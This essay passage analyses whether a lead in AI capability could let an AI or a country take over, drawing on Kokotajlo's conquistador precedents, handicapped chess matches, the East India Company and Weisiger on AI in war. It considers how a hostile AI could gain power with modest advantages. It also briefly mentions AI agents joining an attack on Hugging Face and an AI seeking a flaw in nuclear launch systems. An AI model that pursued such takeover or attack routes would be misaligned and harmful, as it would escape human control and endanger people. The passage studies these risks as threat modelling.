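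How much a lead in months matters depends mainly on how many times ability doubles in that time. If each new generation of AI doubles ability and takes a month to build, a four-month lead is worth a factor of 16. The leader's advantage can also grow over time, even if growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that feedback with a fixed generation time can make the logarithm of ability grow exponentially. If that logarithm doubles every year, a leader four months ahead has about six times the ability of a follower that has improved a thousandfold since the start, and about 36 times its ability once the follower has improved a millionfold.

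These ratios measure ability rather than power. Suppose that reasoning accounts for 30% of an economy's spending, that σ is 0.5, and that one country has five times as much reasoning as another but the same amount of everything else. By the formula for weak links, it would produce only about 32% more. Weak links limit production in this way, but as Jones warned, they can help an attacker, who may need to find only one.

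### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an AI could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined, though some people disagree. He noted that he isn't a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace, lost many men fleeing the capital when its people rebelled, and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he captured ports around the Indian Ocean, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

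Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also had more experience of this kind of conquest, so they were better at choosing allies and knowing when they could break a promise. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might win great power with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning.

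But Cortés's local allies did most of the fighting. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule. The people of Tlaxcala, his main allies, probably saw the war as one between Mexican states in which some useful foreigners had joined their side. Their help makes the military achievement less astonishing, but the precedent isn't much more comforting, because Cortés had few resources of his own and used other people's, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies.

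Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Mexico with Spanish soldiers in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor within months. The Incas were suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso won without help from disease.

But Afonso's victories are weaker evidence than they look. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the industrial age. The Portuguese usually deferred to rulers they couldn't defeat, and they could hold ports in Asia partly because the great land empires cared little about the sea. Kokotajlo says that Afonso had completed his plan to control the ocean's trade by 1513, but that year he failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and merchants kept using the Red Sea route.

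Some conquistadors failed spectacularly, though Kokotajlo says that such failures were few. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the soldiers sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their land independent for three centuries. The Mapuche had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, which suggests that a centralised state may be easier to take over than a scattered people.

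The conquests of Mexico and Peru show that a small group with a modest lead can sometimes defeat a far larger society, especially a divided one, but not that it can defeat everyone. Cortés and Pizarro could not have resisted the combined powers of Europe, and the king of Portugal replaced Afonso de Albuquerque as governor of Portuguese India while Albuquerque was still at sea.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

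Britain had a much larger lead after it industrialised. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that it made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 23% in 1880, with less than 3% of the world's people. This lead helped it win wars against countries without modern industry, such as China. But it never had a decisive advantage over the other great powers, and it fought Russia in the 1850s with France as an ally.

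Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its industry. It was illegal for skilled workers to emigrate until 1824, and Parliament restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed for America having memorized the design of the machines. He had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island by the end of the following year. By 1900 the United States was manufacturing more than Britain, and by 1913 Germany was too.

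Slow growth also limited the value of Britain's head start. If an economy grows by 2% a year, a fifty-year lead makes the leader only 2.7 times as rich as a follower on the same path. A four-month lead gives a similar advantage, a factor of two, if ability doubles every four months.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy but didn't use the bomb to force agreement when the Soviet Union refused.

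One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Rosenberg found that it had nine in mid-1946 and 13 in mid-1947, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities could kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe.

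American leaders also held back because they didn't want to start another war. Some people urged them to be bolder, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who at times favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb. Bostrom points out that a machine might not share the doubts and scruples that restrain human governments. So the monopoly is better evidence that even a revolutionary weapon takes years to turn into overwhelming force than that every possible leader would be as cautious. By the time the Americans had a large stockpile, the Soviet Union had its own bomb, a close copy of an American design that spies had passed to it.

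### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is a cleaner test of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start without some of the pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, describes playing against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without both bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed another 30 to get a win.

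These results underestimate what skill can do, because Stockfish isn't designed to play with missing pieces. It searches for the moves that work best against perfect replies, but without a queen, every move loses to perfect replies. Its search therefore gives little preference to moves that set traps for an opponent who makes mistakes. Volunteers on a rival program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions that avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated.

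Extra calculation didn't always help these versions. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), earlier ones improved as they examined more positions, but only up to about 800 positions when they played without a queen. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary programs, which are worse at these games. A new search method gained them about 150 rating points against humans online. Some of the benefit of greater intelligence therefore depends on understanding the opponent correctly.

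New versions of the chess program Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, 14–2 in fast games when they started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when they started without a rook, according to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project (*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). Nakamura drew a match at an even faster speed when the program started without its queen.

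Humans do much better when they have longer to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which the program started without a rook and the humans had at least 90 minutes each. The program won 18, drew eight and lost five, a score of 71%. In games of about three minutes a side, it had scored 75% against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged about 550 points higher than those of the players in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that at the slower speed, a human rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would be an even match for the program without a rook, and a strong grandmaster would be an even match for it without a knight.

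Even one extra second per move can matter. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the program gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. It scored over 86% in about 300 fast games, many against strong masters. The organisers then let players use a time limit that added a second per move. Several grandmasters still lost, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, eventually won 20–14.

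Most humans given these handicaps would have no hope against an equal, so superior play can overcome a lot. But chess leaves out much of what decided the conquests. Cortés could win over the other side's troops, which has no equivalent in chess. Chess players also can't hide a piece, invent a new one or refuse to play. titotal thinks most of these differences favour the more intelligent side, but adds that this side's disadvantage in resources could also be far larger than a queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity.

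The humans in these matches also had to play without help. A club player with an extra rook and advice from an ordinary chess program would almost certainly beat Leela, even if Leela were slightly stronger than the program. Similarly, a rival with more resources and somewhat worse AI would be a much tougher opponent than one with no AI. This supports Ball's view that people would use their own AI against a machine gathering power.

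### One mind or a million employees

Patel thinks games such as Go give people the wrong idea of power because they reward little besides strategic reasoning. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept a government that gives him authority, not because he can outthink them all. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones in the usual ways, such as by selling better or cheaper products, and doesn't expect a single machine to outwit everyone.

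One reply is that, for machines, a single mind and a large organisation may be almost the same thing. A company could run a million copies of one model as researchers, salesmen and managers, all sharing what they learned. So far, AI agents have mostly worked together badly, but the 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face cooperated well enough to do damage, despite their false beliefs.

Even if a million copies of an AI agreed perfectly, people would not have to obey them. The copies would still have no right to sign a contract, own a power station or command an army unless people gave it to them. They would need this authority less if they could do more of the physical work themselves or work through people who already had it, as Pizarro did through the Inca emperor.

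Ordinary competition could also end in domination. Suppose automated firms own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. They would own half of the total after about 34 years, or after about seven if their wealth doubled every year. Governments could tax the firms or break them up long before then, unless the firms had gained too much political influence.

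The English East India Company, which began in 1600 as a trading business, is a warning. In 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 men against the ruler of Bengal's army of about 50,000. He won because he had arranged for one of the ruler's commanders to change sides. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and by the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. It grew through trade, borrowed money, local allies and force, so Patel may well be right about how power works, but that would not make the result any safer. The British state remained stronger than the company, however, and took over its territories in 1858.

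### What a military lead could do

Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania) that it is easy to overstate how much general AI would help a country in war. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some battles. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a dangerous gamble, because quicker French and British commanders could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might have recognised that gamble as the best one available, but the attack could still have failed.

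Weisiger is right that no genius can reliably beat someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random. But people are bad at being random, and a government can't randomize the location of its dams and factories. A better strategist may also win a long war without winning every battle.

He makes a stronger point about supplies. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. A weapon that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army with excellent AI would therefore have to keep replacing the machines it lost, and could fight only as fast as its factories supplied them.

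Weisiger expects AI to be most useful in cyberattacks, though he says it would have no reliable way into systems disconnected from the internet. Attackers can still sometimes get into such systems. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick.

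Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to imposing one's will on everyone. If a country has 200 hidden warheads and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. To have a 90% chance, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each warhead. An AI would do better to look for a flaw that all the warheads share, perhaps in the system that sends the order to launch. Such a flaw may exist, but a government that acted on an AI's claim to have found one would be taking a terrible risk.

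Weisiger adds that military victory doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had ample firepower in Iraq and Afghanistan but couldn't establish the kind of government it wanted in either country. AI might make propaganda more persuasive, but people who suspected a machine wrote it might resist even harder. He concludes that countries have less reason than many people suppose to race for general AI or to attack a rival that is close to building it.

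Weisiger mostly considers how better decisions and faster weapons would affect countries whose economies are otherwise much the same. His argument relies on a limit on supplies, which would loosen if AI also let one country build factories much faster than its rivals.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that accelerating growth could let a country with an early lead come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone.

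If one economy starts 50% larger than another and both grow by the same percentage each year, it stays 50% larger. If each economy's percentage growth rate is instead proportional to its size, as in Kremer's model of population, the lead widens. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only two and a half times, so the larger one is six times its size.

This depends on each economy growing only from its own discoveries and machines. If ideas spread freely, both would grow at a rate set by their combined size, and the larger would stay 50% ahead. A leader that wanted to pull away would therefore have to keep its AI and inventions to itself. Britain tried to keep its inventions to itself in the eighteenth century with laws against emigration, but the laws failed. Secrecy may be easier for a company that can keep its best model on its own computers, but a thief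 can copy a model much faster than Slater could build a mill.

The leader would also need other countries' goods. The most advanced chips require Dutch machines with German mirrors, and most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan. Rivals that feared a decisive advantage could refuse to supply the leader while it still depended on them. The leader might eventually be able to build everything at home, but it would have to do so before the others acted together.

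### How far behind the followers are

So far, the leading AI companies have not pulled away from their followers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has recently doubled about every four months, so the leaders are about one doubling ahead on that measure. Being able to complete tasks twice as long is a valuable lead in business, but it isn't enough to take over the world.

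The true lead could be larger than a comparison of public models shows, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Followers can train their own models on the answers a leader's model gives to customers. If the leader stopped selling access to its best model and used it only for research, followers would lose this help, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how far behind the followers were. But the leader would also give up revenue it might need to pay for computers.

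Ord warns that if AI speeds up its own development, the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind will widen, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He suggests considering restrictions, including a limit on how much AI may improve each month. Such a limit would also cap the advantage a lead could give. For example, if no laboratory could double its AI's ability in less than two months, a laboratory four months ahead could have AI at most four times as capable as its rival's.
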